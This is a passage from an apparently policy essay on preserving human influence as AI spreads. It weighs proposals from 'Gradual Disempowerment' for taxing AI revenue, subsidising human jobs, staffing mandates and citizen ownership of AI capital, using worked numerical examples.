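The trading rules are the most developed of these controls, but they were designed to limit financial and market risks rather than to preserve human influence. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, brokers must control their risks so that they don't endanger their own finances, other firms, fair trading or the financial system. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 six months after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Failures of this kind cost identifiable firms money within minutes, so the industry has its own reasons to prevent them. Brokers don't have the same incentive to preserve people's influence over investment, because they aren't charged when people lose it.

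An exchange could satisfy these rules even if AI agents made every investment decision on it. Its members would need staff to authorise and monitor the algorithms, and executives to certify the controls, but one person can authorise an algorithm that places millions of orders.

A regulator concerned only with stability may even want less human involvement, because automatic limits can work better than human approval. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's software blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, and the bank sold about $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the rest.

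Financial regulators could still use their existing powers to protect human influence. EU firms already have to report whether a person or an algorithm within the firm made the investment decision behind a trade. Regulators could publish the share of these decisions made by algorithms and, if legislators agreed, cap it. Firms would then have a reason to enter an employee's name for decisions that software had made, so inspectors would need to check whether the people named had really made them.

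## Taxing AI-generated revenue

Kulveit and colleagues' remaining legal proposal is a set of progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue. Companies could use AI as much as they liked but would pay tax on the revenue it generated. A tax office would first need to know how much of a company's revenue came from AI. Company accounts don't show this, because revenue usually comes from people and software working in combination.

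### Revenue that people and AI earn together

Suppose a bookkeeping company earns $100 million in revenue a year. It spends $10 million on AI and $30 million on staff, has replaced 200 jobs that paid $60,000 each, and makes $30 million in profit. If it gave up AI and kept its current staff, its revenue would fall to $60 million. If it kept AI and dismissed all its staff, its revenue would fall to $5 million, because few clients would trust the software alone.

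AI therefore adds $40 million to what the staff could earn alone, and the staff add $95 million to what AI could earn alone. Those contributions come to $135 million, which is more than the company earns. The tax office could divide the revenue by cost instead. AI accounts for a quarter of the $40 million that the company spends on AI and staff, so it would get credit for $25 million. Or the tax office could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what AI adds when it comes before the staff and when it comes after them:

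($5 million + $40 million) ÷ 2 = $22.5 million.

By the same method, the staff's share is $77.5 million, so the shares add up to the total. But nobody can observe what the company would have earned without AI or without people, and the company would have a strong incentive to supply estimates that favor it.

American legislators have mostly avoided this problem by taxing companies that sell AI. Under that approach, the bookkeeping company has no AI revenue and its supplier has $10 million, documented by an invoice. But there is no invoice when a company builds a model for its own use, and someone still has to decide which companies count as AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tax AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that the bill's definition would cover Tesla, Waymo,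 Nvidia and Dell.

### The tax that the government loses

About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. A worker on $60,000 and her employer together pay payroll taxes of 15.3 per cent, or $9,180. If she is single, takes the standard deduction and has no other income, she also owes about $5,020 in federal income tax for 2026. For the 200 lost jobs, the government loses

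200 × ($9,180 + $5,020) = $2.84 million a year.

This assumes that none of the 200 finds other work. If half of them found jobs at the same pay, the loss would be half as large. The government also recovers a little through corporate tax. If the AI spending only replaces these workers, the company saves $12 million in wages and $0.92 million in its share of payroll taxes, and spends $10 million on AI. Its profit rises by $2.92 million, on which it owes $0.61 million at the 21 per cent corporate rate. Its AI supplier may owe nothing on the $10 million. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

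The table applies five possible taxes to the bookkeeping company. The 3 per cent rate on AI use comes from a bill in the House of Representatives, and the rate on lost wages matches payroll taxes. The other rates are illustrative.

| Tax base | Who pays | Assumed tax | Yield | Rate needed to raise $2.84 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | The AI supplier | 3% of $10 million | $300,000 | 28.4% |
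| Wages deemed lost to AI | The employer | 15.3% of $12 million | $1.84 million | 23.7% |
| Profit | The company | 5 extra points on $30 million | $1.5 million | 9.5 points |
| Excess profit | The company | 25% of $10 million | $2.5 million | 28.4% |
| Capital income | Shareholders | 5 extra points on $23.7 million | $1.19 million | 12 points |

Excess profit here means profit above a normal return of 10 per cent on $200 million of capital. Capital income is the profit left after current corporate tax, assuming the company pays it all out as dividends to shareholders who owe American tax.

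### Taxing AI use

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and suppliers commonly bill business customers by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax, a percentage charge on these bills. At a rate of 10 per cent, a supplier would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it bills. The cloud companies that run the models would check suppliers' reports in up to three stages.

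1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company compares the reported token count with its own usage records, without access to the workings of the model.
2. If that fails, the supplier pays a norm rate based on average use of that type of model. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from Norway.
3. If the norm rate fails too, auditors carry out a white-box audit, in which the supplier has to show them how the model generated its output.

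A supplier could cheat by splitting the same text into tokens differently, secretly substituting a cheaper model, or hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax highly for auditability, but they concede that black-box audits and norm rates are still unsolved problems. For now, that leaves only the white-box audit, which they want to keep as a last resort because it raises intellectual property concerns.

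Much of this apparatus may be unnecessary, because a tax of 10 per cent of a bill depends on the dollars billed, not on the number of tokens, and customers have copies of their bills. A supplier gains by overstating its tokens to customers and understating them to the tax office, so comparing the two sets of records would expose the misreporting. Counting tokens matters mainly where nobody bills by the token, as with free chatbots, flat-rate subscriptions and models that companies run for their own use.

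Those in-house models are the hardest to tax. If the bookkeeping company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone copy it, and runs it on its own chips, no supplier or cloud company can report the use. Irwin and colleagues suggest researching registers of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Under the House bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The tax office would then have to judge which uses replace workers, which a token tax otherwise doesn't require.

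Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. If a developer generates the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on FLOPs halves, although the output displaces just as much human work. They argue that a token tax would stay constant. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, so their tax would also halve if competition made the supplier pass on its savings by halving its price.

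A fixed charge has the opposite problem, since its effective rate rises as token prices fall. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10 per cent when a million tokens cost $10, and 100 per cent when they cost $1. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, claims that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. Even if prices fell much more slowly, legislators would need to revise the charge constantly.

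Irwin and colleagues recommend taxing only final consumption of AI. A household that subscribed to a chatbot would pay the tax, but a company that used the same model to replace 200 people would not. The recommendation follows the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who argue in an article for Brookings that taxing sales between businesses would make taxes build up from one sale to the next and discourage companies from using AI in production. The exemption is standard tax design, but it fits badly with Irwin and colleagues' other aim of stopping the tax system from favouring machines over workers, because an employer who chose a model over a bookkeeper would not pay the tax.

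"Progressive" could mean several things. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold. A legislature could also set higher rates for larger suppliers, but a supplier can have large revenue and still lose money. The rates in the House bill rise with unemployment. This makes the tax more responsive to job losses but doesn't make it progressive, because every supplier's rate rises at once.

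### Taxing wages lost to automation

A charge on lost wages would fall on the employer that replaced people, and it would replace payroll tax revenue most directly. But it would be hard to prove why a job disappeared. The bookkeeping company might have lost clients or moved some of the work abroad. California's new layoff notices, which must list the functions being automated, would give a tax office some initial evidence. But fewer employers would disclose automation in those notices if doing so cost them $9,180 per job each year.

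The company could also avoid dismissing anyone by not replacing bookkeepers who leave. A competitor founded last year with AI and 50 employees would owe nothing, because it never had employees for AI to replace. The tax would therefore favour new companies over old ones, even where the new ones needed fewer people.

Another question is how long the charge should last. One year would raise $1.84 million and ten years $18.4 million, but some of the 200 workers would have retired or changed jobs in that time anyway. The rate could rise with the number of jobs replaced or with the pay of each job. Replacing ten clerks on $60,000 each removes the same amount of wages as replacing one executive on $600,000, but the first option would set a higher rate for the clerks and the second a higher rate for the executive.

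### Taxing profits and excess profits

Tax offices already measure profit, so a higher profit tax wouldn't require a definition of AI. But it wouldn't distinguish between companies that need people and companies that don't. A company with 1,000 employees and $30 million in profit would owe as much as a company with the same profit and no employees.

An excess profits tax would focus on unusually large gains. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, tax economists Gordon and Patel explain that taxing a true windfall wouldn't discourage AI use, because the investment behind it would still have been worth making. They also warn that windfalls are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away. The amount taxed depends heavily on what return counts as normal. The bookkeeping company's excess profit is $10 million if a normal return is 10 per cent, but $20 million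 if it is 5 per cent. Software companies often have little physical capital, so their returns can look enormous unless the law also counts their research spending as capital.

Companies can reduce their taxable profit by borrowing and deducting the interest, or by booking profit in another country. It is also unclear what "progressive" means for a tax on profits, because a rate that rises with profit doesn't necessarily take more from richer people. A company with $30 million in profit may belong to a pension fund with 50,000 members, while one with $1 million may belong to a billionaire.

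### Taxing capital income

People pay the tax on dividends, interest and capital gains, so "progressive" here has its ordinary meaning of a rate that rises with a person's income. The tax would also reach the gains from AI whichever company earns them, such as the supplier, the chip maker or the bookkeeping company.

However, many shareholders don't pay it. In 2020, Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated that taxable accounts held only about a quarter of American company shares. The rest belonged mostly to foreigners and retirement accounts. If taxable accounts held the same fraction of the bookkeeping company's shares, the 5 extra points would raise about $296,000 instead of $1.19 million. Wealthy shareholders can also keep their shares until they die. The tax code then resets the purchase price to the current value, so the heirs never owe tax on the earlier gain.

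Gordon and Patel think that better taxation of capital income would do more than a special tax on AI. They cite projections by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which federal debt reaches 175 per cent of GDP in 30 years without AI, and AI lowers that figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. The largest reduction comes in a scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the richest people. If capital income were taxed at ordinary income tax rates in that scenario, debt would fall below its present level of 101 per cent of GDP.

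These projections undermine the simplest fiscal argument for taxing AI. The $2.84 million that the bookkeeping company's departed staff no longer pay is a real loss, but that figure leaves out any new income AI produces elsewhere in the economy. Other estimates are more pessimistic. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a Windfall Trust report in which, in the worst case, labour displacement cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15 per cent.

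### When economic theory favours a tax on automation

Economists usually start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. If a government can tax income and consumption well enough, it shouldn't tax the inputs that companies use, because taxing them makes production less efficient and leaves less to redistribute. AI that a company buys is an input, so the case for taxing it depends on limits to what the government can do with its other taxes.

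Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study one such limit in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs, young people choose which kind of work to train for, and older routine workers can no longer switch. The government can't set different income taxes for different occupations, but a robot tax helps the older routine workers indirectly by keeping up demand for their labour. The best policy is therefore to tax robots while these workers are still working. Once they have retired, the best rate is zero, because everyone still working could choose a job knowing that robots exist.

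This conclusion depends on non-routine jobs being available. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in almost every role, which would leave young people with no safe jobs to choose. The model doesn't show that a permanent tax would then be right, since a tax can do little for the wages of people nobody wants to hire at any wage. But its result of zero can't settle whether AI should be taxed permanently.

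In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning assume the government already has a flexible income tax and ask how much a robot tax would add by changing the distribution of wages. Using evidence of how industrial robots affected American pay, they estimate that the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. Applied to the bookkeeping company's AI spending, those rates would raise between $100,000 and $370,000, at most 13 per cent of the lost tax. The paper also shows that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality grows. But factory robots displaced a fairly narrow group of workers, so these figures are weak evidence about AI that writes, plans and keeps accounts.

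Korinek and Lockwood ask how a government can finance itself as labour income shrinks. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most revenue that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how far people's taxable earnings shrink in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 per cent of GDP when capital receives 40 per cent of income. It drops to 26 per cent when capital receives 70 per cent, and to 9.5 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent. No increase in rates can get past it.

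Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting to consumption taxes while people remain the main consumers. These taxes would stop working well in a later stage when AI systems produce most things and consume much of what they produce. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' own capital, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting. Suppose that capital is worth $1 trillion and grows by 10 per cent a year. A government that takes 10 per cent each year collects $100 billion annually. One that takes 4 per cent collects only $40 billion at first, but the remaining capital keeps growing, and the government's annual revenue passes $100 billion after about 16 years. The best rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present.

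A government that relied on this revenue would be an almost pure rentier state. Irwin and colleagues want a token tax in place before governments reach that point. But the token tax would also make government revenue depend on AI. It would be a better safeguard if households paid it out of wages, as they can today, than out of money from the state.

### Whether the tax would slow useful investment

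ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) objects that people who want to tax computing power overlook AI's economic benefits. Irwin and colleagues take this kind of objection seriously, citing evidence that inventors move to places with lower taxes and that higher taxes reduce the number of patents. In response, they propose exempting small companies and business use, and phasing in the tax only once AI has transformed the economy. Waiting would protect investment, but by then the companies that owe the tax might be powerful enough to block it.

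Only a large tax would stop the bookkeeping company from replacing its staff. Replacing 200 people with AI saved it $2.92 million a year after the cost of the AI. Even if the supplier passed on the whole of a 3 per cent tax, the company would pay an extra $300,000 and would still replace them. It would keep its staff only if the tax exceeded 29.2 per cent. The government would need a rate of 28.4 per cent to replace its lost revenue, which is just below the point at which the company would keep its staff and the government would collect no AI tax from it.

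Gordon and Patel also argue in general terms that a tax can't both greatly reduce AI use and raise a lot of revenue. They see this as a reason to doubt AI taxes. Someone whose main concern is human influence might be content with the tax that raises nothing, since the company would then still need its 200 bookkeepers, though its clients would go without cheaper bookkeeping. But the tax would have to keep rising as the AI got cheaper. If the price of the AI fell to $5 million, the company would keep its staff only if the tax were at least about 158 per cent.

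Supporters reply that AI taxes would only correct an existing tax bias towards automation. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. The Tax Foundation denies that the code favours automation, noting that companies can deduct workers' pay in full but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* adds that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40 per cent.

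The Tax Foundation is right about the company's own deductions, but it leaves out payroll tax. A bookkeeper paid $60,000 costs the company $64,590 with payroll tax, while AI priced at $60,000 costs that amount plus any sales tax. Economists generally think workers bear much of the payroll tax through lower pay, so the bias toward AI is smaller than this comparison suggests. It still seems large enough to justify a modest correction, but not a 28 per cent tax.

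### Tax as a means of control

In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025), a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, proposes using tax mainly to change how AI behaves rather than to raise revenue, much as governments tax alcohol and cigarettes to discourage drinking and smoking. He points out that an ideal tax of this kind raises no revenue, because the taxed behaviour stops.

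His proposal covers "autonomous AI", by which he means programs that learn from experience and that their programmers can't entirely control. It would work in three steps.

1. The law makes a company fully liable for everything its AI program does wrong, unless the program has its own separate corporation. Avi-Yonah expects every AI company to set one up in order to limit its liability.
2. The government scores each program on indices of harm, such as how often it makes things up or how much copyrighted material its developer used to train it.
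3. The program's corporation pays an income tax that depends on its scores. Countries would tax programs according to where their users are, because servers and programmers are easy to move.

Suppose the tax rate starts at 20 per cent and rises by one point for every 1 per cent of a program's test answers that are false. A program with $10 million of annual income and 5 per cent false answers would owe $2.5 million. Cutting its false answers to 1 per cent would save $400,000 a year, so its developer would have a reason to spend up to that much on the improvement. Avi-Yonah prefers this tax to the EU's AI Act because a government can revise an index more easily than a list of forbidden or high-risk uses.

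An income tax is an odd choice here because the parent company could charge the program's corporation so much for computing power that it never made a profit. The corporation would then owe no income tax, even with a terrible score. A tax on the program's sales would be harder to avoid. Limited liability also means that a victim could collect only what the program's corporation owned, the same weakness that Zucca finds in AI personhood.

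The indices may also be unreliable. Avi-Yonah models them on the ratings that investors use to judge companies' environmental, social and governance records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54. Investors can choose the agency they trust, but a taxpayer facing a higher bill would go to court over which measure was right.

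Avi-Yonah's indices measure harm, but a legislature could add one for human participation, such as the share of a program's decisions that a person had properly reviewed. The bookkeeping company would then save money by keeping some of its reviewers, and the government wouldn't have to decide in advance which tasks they should do. However, a company could choose to pay the tax and dispense with its reviewers. That may be acceptable for bookkeeping, but a legislature that lets only doctors refuse surgery presumably doesn't want anyone to be able to pay a tax to have a program make that decision instead.

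### Proposals at the end of 2026

In October 2025, Sanders and the minority staff of a Senate committee published a report that called for a robot tax. According to the Tax Foundation, the proposal would put excise taxes on automating technology and end full deductions for equipment investment. Legislators proposed several more specific plans in 2026.

| Proposal | What it would tax or change | Position in late November 2026 |
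|---|---|---|
| Senator Schatz's draft | AI companies' revenue, at a progressive rate | Made known in March |
| Senator Sanders's S. 4825 | AI companies' stock: a 50% share for the government | Introduced in June |
| Senator Warner's S. 5054 | Ends immediate deduction of AI data centres' investment costs | Introduced in July |
| Representative Casar's H.R. 10044 | Token value at 2% or AI revenue at 3%, whichever yields more | In two House committees since August |
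| Representative Salinas's H.R. 10102 | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced in August |
| Senator Wyden's draft | Data centres' gross receipts, at a rate still to be decided | Discussion draft |

Congress had passed none of them by then, and the four numbered bills will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Senator Brian Schatz's plan comes closest to the wording in *Gradual Disempowerment*. His office describes it as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on the revenue of AI companies (quoted in Kumaresan, *AI Tax Coming?*, 2026). Non-deductible means a company couldn't subtract the tax when calculating its taxable profit.

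Casar's bill contains the most detail on AI use. The rates of 2 and 3 per cent apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* reports that the bill measures unemployment by U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work, and would tax transactions from a year after it became law. In Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, Casar argues that the tax would work "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit". This is the best argument for taxing sales instead of profits, although a company making a loss would have to borrow to pay.

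AI companies have discussed such taxes but have not committed to a bill. In an interview with Axios in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a tax of about 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue. Anthropic later organised a symposium on policy responses to AI, for which Korinek and Lockwood proposed taxes on tokens, robots and digital services. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 whether they supported the proposed taxes, neither responded.

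Data centres look like a more likely target. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that the November elections gave the Democrats large majorities in both chambers, and that Wyden will chair the Senate committee responsible for taxes. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) argues that Wyden's whole package may not pass, but that Congress could easily remove some of the industry's tax breaks. Some Republicans also want this. Akin cites an estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. President Trump could veto any of these measures, though he has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026).

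Taxing data centres is popular partly because many voters don't want to live near one, and it is easy because electricity meters and building records already exist. Salinas estimates that her charge would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. An electricity tax avoids having to determine what AI generated, but it treats a model that replaces 200 bookkeepers the same as one that helps 200 bookkeepers do better work if both use the same amount of power.

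## Using the revenue to pay for human participation

Kulveit and colleagues want the tax on AI to redistribute money to people and "subsidize human participation in key sectors". Redistribution would give people an income whether or not they work. The subsidy would keep them in jobs that AI could do for less. This seems to address the paper's main concern more directly, since that concern is that firms and governments will stop needing people. But Kulveit and colleagues don't name the key sectors or describe the subsidy.

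A government could keep people in work in at least three ways. It could pay employers part of the wage of each worker they keep. It could hire people itself, such as court clerks or teaching assistants. Or it could impose a staffing mandate, which requires firms to use a minimum number of people for some activity. A mandate needs no tax revenue, because the firms and their customers pay for it.

### What it costs to match an AI system's price

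Suppose a person costs an employer $30 an hour and an equally good AI system costs $2. If the government pays the $28 difference, the employer has no financial reason to prefer the AI. For a job of 1,800 hours a year, the subsidy is

$28 × 1,800 = $50,400,

so a million jobs would cost $50.4 billion a year. That comes to about $148 for each of 340 million Americans, which the country could afford. Fifty million jobs would cost $2.52 trillion, roughly a third of what the federal government now spends.

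The table shows how the cost changes as AI becomes cheaper or better. The second column is the cost of mistakes that a person would make but the AI would not.

| AI's price per hour | Cost of extra human mistakes per hour | Subsidy per hour | Subsidy per job | Subsidy for a million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $20 | $36,000 | $36.0 billion |
| $2 | $0 | $28 | $50,400 | $50.4 billion |
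| $0.20 | $0 | $29.80 | $53,640 | $53.6 billion |
| $2 | $10 | $38 | $68,400 | $68.4 billion |
| $2 | $100 | $128 | $230,400 | $230.4 billion |

Once AI is cheap, further price cuts barely raise the subsidy, since even free AI would bring it only to $54,000 per job, the person's whole cost. Better AI is a bigger problem because the cost of human mistakes has no such limit. Once those mistakes cost more than $2 an hour, the subsidy exceeds the person's wage, and the government is paying employers to take on people they wouldn't employ for free. The employers' best response is to collect the money and give those people nothing important to do.

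A tax on AI use also raises little when AI is cheap. At $2 an hour, the AI that replaces one person costs $3,600 a year, and a 3 per cent tax on its use raises $108. The government would need the tax from 467 replaced jobs to subsidise one remaining job. A tax on profits or capital income might raise far more.

Some of the money would go to employers who would have kept their staff anyway. If the government subsidised three million jobs to save one million, it would spend $151,200 for each job saved. The United States had a similar problem during the pandemic, when it lent small businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans if they kept paying their workers. In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), the economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. A subsidy to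 protect jobs from AI would waste less over time, because fewer employers would keep their staff without it.

### Two people on every train

American railways offer a recent example of a staffing mandate. Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved, according to a 2026 federal appeals court ruling on the mandate (*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Eleventh Circuit). In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, required at least two crew members on most trains. Smaller railways can use one person on some trains if they notify the agency. The largest railways must first show that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer".

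The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) estimates the rule's cost at $6.6 million over ten years, or about $945,000 a year. This covers paperwork, risk assessments and alerters (devices that stop a train if its driver stops responding). It excludes wages for second crew members because the agency reasoned that railways could apply to operate without them. If a crew member costs $100,000 a year and railways would otherwise have removed 5,000 of them, the rule costs railways $500 million a year, more than 500 times the official estimate.

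The Eleventh Circuit's judges disagreed about this omission when the court upheld the rule by two votes to one in August 2026. The majority thought the lost savings were speculative because the railways hadn't shown that the agency would refuse their applications. Judge Branch dissented, calling the missing wages a "serious flaw" and noting that the agency itself expected two-person crews to remain the norm. On 25 September, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups were asking the full court to rehear the case.

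The train crews already had influence before the mandate existed. According to WDEZ, a radio station, unions fought to maintain crew levels after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. More than 98.5 per cent of the roughly 13,500 comments the agency received supported its proposal. The crews' union later joined the court case to defend the rule.

The mandate probably helps the union keep this influence. It preserves jobs for members and gives them 60 days to comment when a railway asks for special approval to run a train with one person. It also means that a strike by conductors can stop a train that one driver could have operated alone. But Congress can block a strike, as it did in December 2022 when it prevented a national rail strike by imposing a contract that many train crews had voted against. The country's dependence on the crews brought them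 attention and a raise of 24 per cent over five years, but the Senate rejected the paid sick leave that the unions wanted.

The rule's more basic weakness as a model for preserving human influence is that the agency can require a second person only for safety. Once a railway proves it can run a train just as safely without that person, it can get approval to remove the job. The protection therefore ends when technology makes the person unnecessary, which is when Kulveit and colleagues think people will most need it.

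### Petrol-station attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and Oregon did the same in 1951. Economists estimate that such bans add roughly 3 to 5 cents to the price of a gallon. At 4 cents, a driver who buys 500 gallons a year pays an extra $20. A station that sells 1.2 million gallons takes in another $48,000, close to the subsidy for one job in the earlier example. Few drivers notice the cost, and it never appears in a government budget.

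These laws gave attendants jobs but little power. The work pays poorly and takes little training, so a station owner can easily replace someone who complains. Station owners, rather than attendants, were the main force behind New Jersey's ban. They lobbied for it after a competitor began undercutting them with self-service. The ban has lasted partly because drivers like it. In a 2022 Rutgers poll, 73 per cent of the state's residents preferred to have someone else fill the tank.

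Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service gas in rural areas first. In August 2023 it let stations in the rest of the state make as many as half of their pumps self-service, and the attendants couldn't prevent it.

Both kinds of law reserve work for people, but train crews have much more influence than petrol station attendants. Conductors need a federal certificate, so railways can't replace them quickly, and a stopped freight train disrupts other businesses within days. If a petrol pump closes, drivers can go to another station. A mandate seems to strengthen the bargaining power of workers who are already organised and hard to replace, but it doesn't create that power by itself.

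### A state that pays its citizens

Section 5.2 of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises an objection to the paper's own tax proposal. If AI puts people out of work and the government supports them with taxes on AI, the government no longer needs tax revenue from the people who depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues write that "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". The state would have to provide for people when the economy didn't, but it would have one less reason to care about them.

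Paying people to work doesn't avoid this objection. Suppose a subsidised worker earns $54,000 a year and pays 20 per cent of it, or $10,800, in tax. If the government spends $50,400 a year to keep her in the job, it would be $39,600 better off without her. She also risks more by protesting than someone with an unconditional income, because an employer or official can dismiss her.

Kuwait comes close to a real test of paying people to participate. About four in five working Kuwaiti citizens have government jobs, and oil pays for most of them. The jobs pay well, but they didn't protect citizens' political rights. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Oil workers have a different kind of leverage because the state depends on their work, but even they don't always win. Their strike over pay in April 2016 briefly cut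 the country's oil output by more than half, and they returned to work after three days, apparently without concessions.

Resource-rich democracies have a better record than one would expect from the objection. Botswana became independent in 1966, found diamonds a year later, and has held regular elections since independence. Diamonds have provided about a third of government revenue. In 2024, after diamond sales slumped, voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years, and it left office peacefully.

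Norway limits how much its government relies on oil. It saves its oil revenue in a fund, aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year, and still taxes its citizens heavily. A government could treat AI revenue the same way, but the method works only while citizens have other income to tax.

Payments that people count on can be cut, as happened in Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid residents an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A formula set the amount until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The next year Alaska's highest court ruled that legislators could decide the amount each year. Residents received $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and an election was near, and $1,000 in 2025. They still have enough influence that politicians compete over the dividend, but they can't guarantee its size.

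In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) argue that pessimism about such payments may be too fatalistic. They point out that nearly every developed country supports elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Rich people keep paying taxes partly because the legal system, which the other taxpayers fund, punishes anyone who stops. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it.

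AI revenue also differs from oil revenue because private companies own most advanced AI systems, whereas governments own most of the world's oil. If taxation leads to representation because governments listen to the people who fund them, a government that gets half of its revenue from five AI companies will listen to those companies. It might become independent mainly of its voters, unlike a rentier ruler, who could become independent of everyone.

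### Giving people ownership

The main alternative is to give people part of the capital that produces the income. Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control over that capital each would give citizens.

With a universal basic income, citizens receive cash and can influence AI companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares for everyone, so it can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends from companies that move abroad. Senator Sanders's bill to give the government half of AI companies' stock would have a similar effect. Universal basic capital goes further by giving the shares to individuals, who would vote and receive dividends directly.

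In practice, it is less clear whether individual shares or a sovereign fund would give citizens more control. Suppose AI companies are worth $50 trillion, and the government gives each of 340 million Americans $50,000 of their shares. These shares would total $17 trillion, or 34 per cent of the companies' value. Each citizen would have a billionth of the votes and little reason to learn how to use them. A sovereign fund with the same 34 per cent could probably decide who sits on each board, but whoever appoints the fund's managers would then hold that power. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that an active, democratically run fund might give citizens more control than scattered shares would.

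People may also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies, partly through later auctions. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop someone from selling her shares to buy a house.

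A government could instead give people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho consider three reasons against this: people may save too little, small investors may not have access to the best investments, and concentrated ownership may harm everyone else. The third matters most here. Each share a person buys slightly reduces the power of the largest owners, which benefits other people as well as the buyer, so people deciding for themselves would buy too few.

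At the far end of the ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens machines with kill switches, which would let each owner direct, shut down or even destroy her own machine. They compare using the switches to going on strike. This is the only scheme in their ranking that would make production depend on ordinary people's cooperation from day to day. They offer it as an extreme case and acknowledge the danger of putting such devices in critical infrastructure. As with a strike, one person switching off one machine would achieve little, and a government with autonomous police could force people to hand over their switches.

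### Why owners might still lose power

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that ownership would be enough, drawing partly on the decline of the landed aristocracy.

1. New technology creates new kinds of capital. Landowners had farms, but the fastest growth came from factories and railways.
2. Nobody can invest in everything. New companies often grow from small sums and stay under their founders' control, so outsiders have no chance to buy in early.
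3. Owners can't capture all the value that their capital creates. To do so, they would have to know what every borrower or tenant could afford to pay, and this is hardest to know when the economy is changing quickly.
4. Even small losses to newcomers add up, and faster growth makes them add up sooner.
5. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen the gap.

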